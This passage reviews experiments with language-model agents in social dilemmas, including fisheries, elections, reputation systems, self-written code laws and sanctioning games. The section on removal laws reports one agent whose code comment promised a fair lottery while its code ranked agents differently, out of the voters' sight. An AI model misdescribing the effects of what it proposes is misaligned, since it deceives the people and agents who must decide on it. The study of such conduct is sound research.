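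Agents could punish others at a loss to themselves. They could also learn from descriptions of how their peers had fared, which the researchers call social learning. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a norm in ordinary language, the group voted, and the program announced the winning norm to everyone. To test the effects of social learning and voting, the researchers removed one or both from groups of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B agents. They ran each combination of model, environment and starting attitudes ten times.

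| Version | Average survival in rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Neither social learning nor voting | 16.2 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 (implied by the other averages) |

Voting thus added about eleven rounds when it was the only channel. Social learning added little and may have reduced the benefit of voting, likely in part because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock runs down, and others may copy it before then.

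This is a fair test of an institution because the models and starting attitudes were the same in every version. But the effect varied by model. With voting only, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds on average, and groups of the other two models lasted 32.3. The vote may have led agents to treat the winning norm as a binding group decision, or it may just have spread the best available guess about how hard to fish. Announcing the same text as outside advice, without a vote, would help distinguish these explanations.

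The experiment does not measure the effect of punishment by language models, because all four versions included it. The researchers removed punishment only from a preliminary simulation with scripted agents, where stocks then ran down faster.

The study shows that restraint can be harmful. The researchers gave some agents an altruistic starting belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were plentiful. When fish regrew slowly, groups of the larger models did better with altruistic beliefs. When fish regrew quickly, altruistic groups of the smaller models sometimes caught so little that a member starved. In that environment, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival, and the mix of starting beliefs for only 2%.

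### Electing a leader

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim. Groups of eight agents fished for up to six rounds, and each round the remaining stock was multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3. In the elected groups, four agents were candidates with assigned personalities and the other four were neutral voters. Each candidate wrote a policy. The winner's policy guided everyone's harvest decisions and the discussion afterwards, but the leader could not enforce it.

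The researchers compared these groups with groups that had no leader and groups with one fixed leader. Across all models and conditions, elected groups survived 128.6% longer than leaderless ones and caught 55.4% more. They also survived 35% longer than groups with fixed leaders. The detailed results for GPT-4o, when the instructions encouraged honesty, put these averages in a different light:

| Leadership | Average survival in rounds | Total catch |
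| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.9 | 118 |
| Fixed, competitive (wants more than the others) | 1.1 | 101 |
| Fixed, individualistic (wants a large catch for itself) | 3.2 | 165 |
| Fixed, altruistic (puts the group before itself) | 5.2 | 182 |
| Fixed, prosocial (values the group's catch and its own) | 5.8 | 221 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 |

Groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than groups that held elections, and groups with a fixed competitive leader did worse than groups with no leader. Who the leader was therefore mattered more than having one. Elections beat the fixed-leader average, but that average includes the groups to which the researchers assigned a competitive leader.

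The elected and leaderless groups also differed in several ways. Half of the agents in an elected group had a personality prompt, and in two of the three mixes of candidates, at least two candidates were altruistic or prosocial. The leaderless agents were all neutral and had no written policy to follow. Some of the improvement could therefore come from kinder agents or from a policy that stated a sensible limit.

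The fixed prosocial leader is better evidence that leadership changed other agents' conduct. One restrained agent in eight can't save a lake if the other seven continue to overfish, so the leader's policy or arguments must have affected them. A useful next experiment would keep the same four candidates and pick the leader by lot. Elections should do better than a lottery, since the voters favoured prosocial and altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes. The real advantage of an election is that voters can choose a good leader when nobody knows the candidates' characters beforehand.

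Defeated candidates kept fishing, though. In the GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive one took about 11.5 tons a round, compared with about 4.7 for the altruistic and prosocial ones.

### Keeping reputations

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 GPT-4o mini agents a way to track one another's reputations. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner and of its own standing, with a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip and decide whether to stay in contact. Some agents began as prosocial and others as self-interested.

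The agents played three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second game, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor trusted a partner to share the proceeds as promised. The table gives the cooperation rate in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

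| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These are the largest effects of the three institutional experiments, and the versions used the same model and kinds of agent. Oddly, reputation worked almost as well when agents could not pass on their opinions through gossip. Most of the benefit must have come from each agent's own records, its choice of partners, or the regular instruction to write about its own standing. That instruction may have reminded agents to behave well. Testing a group that wrote the same assessments but could not use them to choose partners would show how much the reminder contributed.

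The result may not carry over to a fishery. In the prisoner's dilemma and the investment game, agents can avoid a partner with a bad reputation, who then loses the gains from dealing with them. In a fishery, an agent that everyone avoids can still take fish from the lake. Of the three games, only the energy-saving game resembles sharing a resource, since agents can free ride on the others' savings. Reputation raised participation there too, which suggests it can work without exclusion, at least in a mild dilemma where agents who cooperate are only inconvenienced.

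None of these three experiments removed an institution from a group of language models partway through a run. Doing so would show whether the agents had learned something from the institution that they could use without it, such as the right size of catch, or had limited their catch only while it was in place.

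## Agents that write and vote on their own laws

Ostrom's third principle is that most people affected by a rule can help change it. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, members could only choose between two ways of sharing that the researchers had written. The leaders elected in GovSim could not enforce their policies. In September 2026, Rehm gave language models more power in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of GovSim's fishery in which agents write laws as computer code, vote on them and live under them.

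### From draft to law

As in Rehm's runs without laws, each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish a round. The agents first harvest, then discuss, and then each may write one law as a short Python function. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game.

The program first tests each law on a copy of the current game. If the law breaks a basic condition, for example by creating resources out of nothing, its author gets two chances to fix it. The agents then vote. They see a one-sentence summary, written by the same model, and a list of the law's immediate effects, but not the code. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal it. By default, the program takes back whatever an agent catches above its legal limit, so nobody has to watch for offenders or give anything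 up to punish them.

Rehm used three levels of scarcity, each with a sustainable catch of half the lake's capacity:

| Setting | Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch | Needed by five agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
| Moderate scarcity | falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 at the end | 35 |
| Severe scarcity | falls from 100 to 56 | 28 at the end | 35 |

Under moderate scarcity, the early surplus exactly covers the later shortage, but only if the agents conserve it. Under severe scarcity, 28 tons can feed four agents but not five. The group must then get resources from outside the lake, remove a member, or let one starve.

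### Results with and without laws

Rehm ran each condition 40 times, five times with each of eight models. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Removing a member by law did not count as starvation, so a group could succeed with only one agent left.

| Setting | Without laws | With laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Moderate scarcity | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Severe scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |
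| Severe scarcity, extended reasoning | – | 27.5% |
| Severe scarcity, treasury of 100 tons | – | 27.5% |
| Severe scarcity, single ruler | – | 15.0% |

When fish were plentiful, 30 groups with laws succeeded, compared with 21 without. Rehm compared the runs in 40 matched pairs. In 25 pairs, both groups succeeded or both failed. In 12, only the group with laws succeeded, and in three, only the group without. If laws made no difference, the 15 pairs with different outcomes would split at least this unevenly 3.5% of the time (p = .035).

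That result would pass the usual 5% threshold if it were the only test, but Rehm made six such comparisons (two measures of survival in three settings), and each adds a chance of a false alarm. If laws had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the six would fall below 5% about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five, and so on. The corrected value is .211, so the benefit of laws under abundance is plausible but not established.

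The effect of laws also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs without laws to four with them, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

The comparison also doesn't show that the laws' binding force made the difference. An agent that drafts a catch limit has to think about how much the group can take, and in the original fishery that figure alone was enough for some models to succeed. A useful control would let agents draft and vote on laws that the program never enforced.

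### Surviving when the lake cannot feed everyone

Under severe scarcity, only one of the 40 groups with laws succeeded. Two changes raised this to 11. In one, the models reasoned at length about each problem before answering. In the other, the treasury started with 100 tons, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. The uncorrected p-values were .006 and .002, and both would stay below .05 even if multiplied by six.

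Groups with extended reasoning and groups with a treasury had the same success rate, but very different outcomes. All 11 successes with extended reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the 11 successes with a treasury kept all five agents. Among all groups that lasted 12 rounds, those with extended reasoning had about two agents left on average, although the lake could feed four, while those with a treasury had more than four.

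Rehm also tried letting one agent enact laws without a vote. Six of 40 groups succeeded, an increase that could be due to chance (p = .062). The rulers enacted every valid law, including all 32 that could remove members, but they passed fewer laws than majorities did (3.3 per run compared with 3.7, or 10.6 with extended reasoning). The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of concentrated power from the effect of making fewer laws.

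### Why laws that removed members failed

Across the three main settings, agents proposed 2,171 valid laws and enacted 531.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim shown to voters | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The laws' code rarely singled out particular agents. A typical law removed any agent that met a general description, and the agent that wrote it learned from the trial run which agents those were. Under severe scarcity and without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own removal laws 66% of the time when only others would be removed, but 19% of the time when they would be removed themselves.

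Self-interest explains only part of the resistance. In the main runs with severe scarcity, even agents who would have been safe approved such laws only 18% of the time, compared with 6% for those who would have been removed.

Rehm sees the vote as the bottleneck, because agents drafted laws that could have saved the group and then rejected them. But voting also protected members from pointless removals. When fish were plentiful, agents proposed 117 laws that could remove someone, and voters rejected all but three. Under severe scarcity, 91 of the 118 laws with a visible victim would have removed at least two agents at once, although a full lake could feed four. Rehm's measure of success does not distinguish needless removals from necessary ones.

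Only one of those 91 laws passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The author promised a fair lottery in a code comment, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had presumably been there equally long, so their order in a list would have decided who stayed. The voters could not have caught this because they didn't see the code.

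### Changing what voters see

Removal laws passed more often when their conditions had not yet been met. To find out why, Rehm took a law from one of the runs. It limited catches when the stock fell below a threshold and removed any agent that then could not meet its needs. He varied the threshold to make two versions, one in which removal would happen immediately and one in which it would happen only in a later crisis, and had models vote on each outside the game.

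Voters approved the law on 8.3% of individual ballots when the removal was immediate and they saw the victim's name in the list of effects, and on 54.7% when the removal was deferred and they saw no effects. If five voters voted independently with these probabilities, a majority would pass the first version about 0.5% of the time and the second about 59% of the time.

The summaries of both versions stated the removal, and two thirds of the voters who saw the deferred law's summary mentioned it when explaining their vote, so the models had not simply missed it. Replacing the summary with the full code reduced approval of the deferred law from 74% to 35%, and of the immediate one from 12% to 4%.

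Rehm then varied the timing and the naming separately:

| When the removal happens | Victim not named | Victim named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Later, if the stock falls | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing had a larger effect on approval than naming the agent who would have to leave. Naming mattered mostly when that agent was the voter. For a deferred law, naming the voter reduced approval from 54% to 15%, while naming another agent reduced it only from 56% to 51%.

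However, an immediate removal is certain, while a deferred one happens only if the stock falls to 10 tons, which it may never do. In the actual games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws where voters could see who would be removed, but only 24 of the 66 deferred ones. A voter could reasonably support a removal rule for emergencies but refuse to remove someone today. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people agree more easily on general rules when they cannot tell how the rules will affect them. The agents' votes fit that argument, so they are weaker evidence of inconsistency than the phrase "the same law" suggests.

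The preview can still miss a law's later effects. In one run, the five agents unanimously passed a law after the preview showed all of them staying in the game. But the law recalculated membership every round, and two rounds later it removed four of them. Testing each law against several possible futures, including one with a nearly empty lake, would have given the agents a better chance of noticing this risk.

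### Telling agents what to value

In another test, Rehm had models vote on a law that removed one named agent, and added short notes to some of the prompts. When the lake could not feed everyone, models voted for their own removal on 34% of ballots without a note. This rose to 91% with a note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with a note about self-interest.

Rehm attributes this swing to a single sentence of framing, but each note has four sentences. The first note describes accepting hard rules as a virtue and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival". The second tells agents to put their own survival above any collective claim, so it is unsurprising that they vote to stay. The notes are closer to instructions about goals than to two descriptions of the same choice, and Rehm calls the effect of the first an upper bound on what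 framing can do.

Two other notes had less predictable effects. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive reduced approval of removing another agent by 10 percentage points. Requiring a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided for, reduced it more, by 28 points. The models reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every note, so these reports were of little use for predicting their votes.

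### How much a vote among agents is worth

People's choices also depend on wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble. When it was worded as "400 people will die", only 22% did, although the two descriptions are equivalent. This 50-point difference is about as large as the one in Rehm's replay, where the two options actually differed.

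*When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan, 2015) reports a survey experiment in which the wording of ballot measures could shift support, but the effect largely disappeared once people saw campaign arguments and endorsements. Rehm's replay had no discussion before the vote. Agents did discuss their rules in the actual games under severe scarcity, and deferred removal laws still passed more often than those with a visible victim (34% compared with 6%). But the two kinds of law also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much difference discussion makes.

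Majority voting corrects individual mistakes only if the voters' mistakes are at least partly independent. All five agents in Rehm's groups ran the same model, so wording that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. Haiku 4.5, for example, approved the replayed law on none of its 60 ballots when the removal was immediate and the victim named, and on all 60 when the removal was deferred, so five of its votes contain hardly more information than one.

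Whoever writes the prompts, summaries and previews therefore has much of the power that the vote appears to give the agents. Ostrom's farmers had a stake in the outcome and could judge a proposal from years of experience, however an official described it. A majority vote among agents is poor evidence that a rule is fair or that its subjects accept it. Voting could still be useful if it produces rules that suit local conditions, which is another of Ostrom's reasons for involving the people affected.

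### Do the rules change anything?

Few other experiments can test that benefit, because the agents' rules often have no consequences. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), models proposed and voted on rules for legal dilemmas about AI. An agent earned 10 points when its proposal won, but nobody carried out the rules. In groups of five copies of Llama 2, agents voted for their own proposals 87% of the time. In mixed groups of ten different models, the rate ranged from 3% to 44%. The mixed groups were also larger, so diversity alone may not explain the difference.

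In Srinivasan and Patapati's *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), 17 agents with detailed life stories simulated politics during a budget crisis and a water shortage. A program scanned their speeches and bills for power-seeking language, such as a proposal to ban the opposition from a debate. The average score was 1.85 with minimal rules, 0.92 with a charter of principles, and 0.45 with both the charter and an AI mediator guiding debate. But the charter was given to the agents as prompt instructions to include minorities and prioritise public welfare, so the lower scores may mean only that they adopted its language. The study also used few runs per condition.

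*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a labour dispute in which a company tried to increase its profits at the expense of three workers, who could sue, protest or strike. A separate language model wrote laws in response to the workers' lawsuits, and other models judged cases and set penalties. The workers' average welfare was 67.5 with evolving laws and 58.8 without any laws. This difference could be due to chance, because there were only six runs per condition and the results varied widely. The workers could prompt new laws by suing but could not vote on them, so the experiment tested legislation but not self-government.

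In Gupta and colleagues' fishery, voting affected how long groups lasted, even though the norms were only text. DeepSeek-R1 agents adjusted their target for fishing effort as the game went on, while GPT-4o agents hardly changed theirs, which may be one reason voting helped GPT-4o groups less.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) provides the best evidence about local conditions. Groups of six agents played a public goods game under one of three arrangements: rules they could amend by majority vote every ten rounds, a fixed constitution found beforehand by automated search, or no constitution. The researchers scored each group from 0 to about 0.6 on productivity, survival and free riding.

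| Multiplier of the common pot | No constitution | Rules by vote | Fixed constitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search had optimised the fixed constitution for a multiplier of 1.5, where it did best. At 0.75, every contribution destroys value, but the constitution still required agents to contribute everything, so it did worse than having no rules. The agents' own rules always helped a little, because the agents could see the multiplier and adapt to it. These results all come from one model, and in a trading game neither kind of constitution made a clear difference.

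Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with a constitution found by automated search, then letting agents amend it. Agents in the simulated town of *Emergence World* (2026, described in a later section) can change their constitution with a 70% vote. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes separate branches of government with automatic enforcement, but according to Rehm it reports no completed evaluation.

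The fixed constitution in the public goods game also instructed agents to spend a token on punishing anyone who contributed less than the maximum. In 30 runs across the three games, no group that wrote its own rules proposed this. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that agents are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members. That conclusion is too strong, since one voted rule they cite is a 5% penalty for low contributions, and Rehm's agents often proposed removal. However, the voting groups made no rule for members to impose penalties at their own expense. Rehm's agents did not need one because the program enforced their laws.

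## Paying to punish: language models choose between institutions

If no program enforces a group's rules, the members have to punish offenders themselves and give something up to do it. People often do this in experiments where they cannot leave the group. It is less obvious that they would choose to join a group that allows punishment over one that doesn't.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach gave people this choice. Gürerk describes the experiment and several follow-ups in his thesis, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007).

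### People move to the group that punishes

Seven populations of 12 people played a public goods game for 30 rounds. Each round, every player joined either a sanctioning group or a sanction-free group. Players then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among that group's members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Players in the sanction-free group kept theirs, while those in the sanctioning group saw what each member had contributed and could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

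In the first round, only 36.9% of players chose the sanctioning group. Its members earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 in the sanction-free group, because they punished free riders heavily. But free riders in the sanction-free group depended on other members' contributions, which soon fell. From the fifth round on, players who contributed at least 15 tokens in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders in the other group. By the last round, 92.9% of players were in the sanctioning group. Over the whole experiment, its members contributed 18.3 tokens on average, while members of the sanction-free group contributed 2.9.

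This started with about 13% of all players, who joined the sanctioning group at once, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished those who gave little. Most later arrivals adopted the same habits. Gürerk reports that 63% of players punished somebody immediately after moving in, although they would have earned more by leaving that to others. Second-order free riding remained possible, but its advantage shrank as offenders became rare. In the last ten rounds, contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as contributors who did not.

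Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication that the researchers had set in advance. The exceptions were Oxford and Warsaw, where members of the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more than the others. In Oxford, only 64% of players ended in that group. More than half of the players in every laboratory chose the sanctioning group in the first round, so the initial reluctance seen in the original experiment did not reappear. In the last round, average contributions in the sanctioning group ranged from 10.7 tokens in Valencia to 19.8 in Zurich.

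People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a public goods game with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, players also punished people who had contributed more than the punisher, and punishment there did little to increase cooperation. This antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law. Lo Iacono and colleagues cite the study when they warn against applying their European results elsewhere. Antisocial punishment may depend on who does the punishing, since it almost vanished when judges made the sanctioning decisions in an experimental study that the economist Ernst Fehr co-wrote.

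### The same choice for language models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had language models play the game. Seven agents played for 15 rounds without communicating, with the same 20 tokens, multiplier of 1.6 and prices for rewards and punishments. Each agent saw its own last five rounds, including the reasons it had given for its choices, and anonymous data about what the others had done. The program renumbered the agents every round, so an agent could punish a low contributor but not recognise it in later rounds.

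An agent's payoff in one round is

(20 − c) + 1.6 × C/n + (20 − s) + r − 3q,

where c is its own contribution, C is the total contributed in its group, n is the number of agents in that group, s is what it spends on rewards and punishments, r is the number of reward tokens it receives and q is the number of punishment tokens it receives. In the sanction-free group, s, r and q are all zero.

Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning group. If everyone contributes 20 tokens, the pot pays each agent 1.6 × 140/7 = 32, and each ends with 52. If one agent contributes nothing, the pot pays each agent 1.6 × 120/7 = 27.4, but that agent keeps the 20 tokens it didn't contribute.

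| Situation | Agent that withholds | Each of the other six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone contributes 20 | – | 52.0 |
| One agent contributes 0, nobody punishes | 67.4 | 47.4 |
| One agent contributes 0, the others spend one token each on punishment | 49.4 | 46.4 |

The agent gains 15.4 tokens by withholding its contribution. Each punishment token removes three, so five are not quite enough to cancel the gain, but six leave the agent worse off than if it had contributed. The six others can deter it by spending one token each, but if any of them spends nothing, another has to spend at least two.

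The researchers tested four conventional models and three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran o3-mini, one of the reasoning models, at three reasoning-effort settings. Most results are averages of five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or less |
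| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 (sanctioning group only) | 92.9% (last round) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
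| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

Groups of conventional models reached high contributions and sustained them. Contributions by o1-mini fell towards zero as its agents left the sanctioning group. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini agents contributed about 10 tokens whatever happened. The remaining two swung between cooperation and defection.

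The human row is not quite comparable with the others. The 18.3-token figure excludes the sanction-free group, and the 92.9% covers only the last round, whereas the models' figures cover all agents and all rounds. The people also played in larger populations and for twice as many rounds. Still, the conventional models' contributions fall within the range that Lo Iacono and colleagues found across European laboratories.

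### Cooperation with little punishment

The cooperative groups of agents used sanctions differently from people. People spent more on punishment than on rewards, while Llama agents gave about 17 rewards for every punishment and GPT-4o agents gave almost nothing but rewards. These groups chose the sanctioning institution and cooperated in it, but that does not show that punishment sustained their cooperation.

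Rewards alone don't work well for people. When Gürerk offered players a choice between a sanction-free group and one that allowed only rewards, contributions in the reward group started fairly high and then declined. A group that allowed only punishment did as well as the original sanctioning group. He suggests that rewards went mostly from one contributor to another and did little to change free riders. Rewards also have to continue for as long as the norm does, whereas a credible threat of punishment uses no tokens while everyone complies. In a group of seven, an agent has a selfish reason to contribute only if it expects at least 15.4 more reward tokens each round for contributing than for withholding.

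The last point makes it hard to interpret a low rate of punishment. The threat may work so well that nobody has to carry it out, or the agents may be inclined to contribute anyway. In these experiments all seven agents used the same model, and no agent using a conventional model ever contributed 5 tokens or less. Agents in such a group have few occasions to punish, so we can learn little from the ratio about what they would do to a real free rider. Adding one o1-mini agent to a group of Llama agents would be more informative.

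Punishment can also be substantial when the ratio is low. Every token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total, rewards only move tokens between agents, and punishment destroys four tokens for each one spent (one from the punisher and three from the target). Given their contributions, GPT-4o agents should have earned 48.2 tokens a round without punishment, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report 48.1. Llama agents should have earned 51.2 but earned only 46.8. The shortfall implies roughly one punishment token per agent per round, all of it directed at agents that had contributed more than 5 tokens. The Llama groups thus contributed the most but earned less than the GPT-4o groups.

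To find out whether the sanctions mattered, researchers need to run the same game without them. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner made this comparison in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), with people sharing a common-pool resource. Sanctions without discussion gained the players little after they had paid for them. Discussion alone helped a lot, and groups that discussed the problem and chose their own sanctions did best. In his dissertation, *Behavior in Silico*, Hugo Dante rebuilt the experiment with language-model agents and reports that they reproduced its central results. His *From Swords to Syntax* (2025) also compares agents in a commons with and without sanctions.

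Dante's result suggests that language models can respond to this combination of talk and sanctions much as people do. However, the 1992 experiment is well known, so the models may have learned its results from text, as critics suspected with the naming game. The game with two groups raises the same doubt, because its prompts begin by telling the agents that they are in a "public goods game". Dante's second chapter varies the rules, prompts and models, which better tests whether the pattern depends on one familiar set-up.

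### Does reasoning make models free ride?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* claims in its full title that reasoning language models "become free-riders". The simple averages support this: the four conventional models contributed 15.4 tokens and the five versions of reasoning models 9.5. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differ from the conventional ones in size, training data and much else. Any of these differences could have lowered contributions.

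The three versions of o3-mini are the best test in the experiment because they differ only in how much the model reasons. Contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Free riding went from 7% to zero to 30%, and average earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0, apparently because the agents lost more to punishment. There was only one run at high effort, so none of these changes is reliable, but they don't form a simple trend. "Free rider" is also a poor description of an agent that contributes half of its tokens every round.

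The agents' explanations suggest another reading, that some of the conventional models' cooperation came from misunderstanding the game. The prompts described the rules without stating a goal. An o1-mini agent reasoned that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct in a group without sanctions. A Llama agent argued that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 0.23 to the agent that gives it, so this argument is mistaken unless the contribution influences what others do (which the agent also mentioned). If such mistakes are common, better reasoning would remove some of the cooperation without changing the weight a model gives to the group's interests. Two quoted explanations can't establish this, and a model's stated reasons may not have produced its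 choice.

Extended reasoning also helped the agents that wrote their own fishing laws. Rehm contrasts this result with the reports that reasoning reduces cooperation. A model that reasons well should be better at pursuing whatever it takes to be its goal, so the effect on a group probably depends on that goal and on whether the rules make cooperation advantageous.

### What newer models do

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The study bears directly on the claim about reasoning, although it did not repeat the game with two groups or include peer punishment.

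When the agents played once and no special rules applied, the five newer models defected almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning, and Qwen3-30B defected although it is not a reasoning model. Reasoning at the moment of choice therefore can't explain which models cooperate and which defect in these games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even conventional models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, the distinction between reasoning and conventional models, on which the earlier study relied, no longer means much.

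However, the researchers had instructed every model to maximise its own points. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that wants only points should defect, so the newer models did as instructed. The result is weak evidence of how they would behave if nobody gave them a goal.

Both studies used GPT-4o, but it behaved very differently in each. In the game with two groups, its agents never gave 5 tokens or less. In CoopEval's public goods game, it contributed nothing about 80% of the time. The CoopEval game lasted one round, had no sanctions and came with an instruction to be selfish, and any of these could explain the difference. A claim that GPT-4o is cooperative therefore needs to specify the game and the prompt.

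### Arrangements that don't need a willing punisher

CoopEval's main purpose was to compare rules that could make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. Two of the rules do this by letting players bind themselves in advance.

Tewolde and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator brings 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A mediator has a similar effect. It is a program that players may let decide for them. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for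 that player.

The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves and chose among the proposals by vote. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% is the payoff if all players defect and 100% is the payoff if all cooperate. The third column shows the average after 1,000 simulated steps of selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
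| --- | --- | --- |
| One round, no special rules | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, who see each other's recent record | 32% | – |
| The same, plus the records of earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, rational players can cooperate fully under any of these arrangements, so the differences come from how the models used them. Under the first row's rules, selection eliminated the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated with one another. The selection step assumes that each model keeps behaving as it did in the recorded matches while users switch to whichever model earns more.

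Reputation did much worse here than in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, whose agents could avoid a partner with a bad record. CoopEval assigned partners at random, and its agents even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. Publishing agents' histories may therefore do little to increase cooperation unless agents can use them to choose whom to deal with.

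A contract avoids the weakness of peer punishment because the offender pays the victim and no third party has to give anything up. But somebody must observe what each player did and collect the payment. A contract can also divide the benefits badly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude averaged 56%. A model can earn more than 100% only because transfers let one player gain what another loses. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. They ran each combination of models only three times, so the ranking of the arrangements is more reliable than the figures for any single model.

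*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) applies a similar idea to a fishery run by language models. When a single greedy agent joined, the stock fell to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent it. When a majority vote returned the offender's catch to the lake at once, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight runs per condition. Returning the catch both cancels the offender's gain and repairs the damage. In the public goods game, by contrast, the six tokens that deter a free rider leave the group 24 tokens poorer and do not replace the missing contribution.

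### Results with a short life

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues queried their models between January and March 2025, and companies have since released several generations of successors. Their ranking of models is now mainly of historical interest, and the CoopEval ranking will also become outdated. An operator can replace every agent in a population in one afternoon, whereas people change slowly enough that a laboratory could repeat the 2006 experiment more than a decade later and expect a similar result.

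The calculations stay valid longer because they depend on the rules of the game. Withholding 20 tokens in a group of seven gains 15.4 whichever model plays. An operator has to measure how a particular model responds to that incentive, using the intended instructions and mix of agents, and repeat the measurement after each update.

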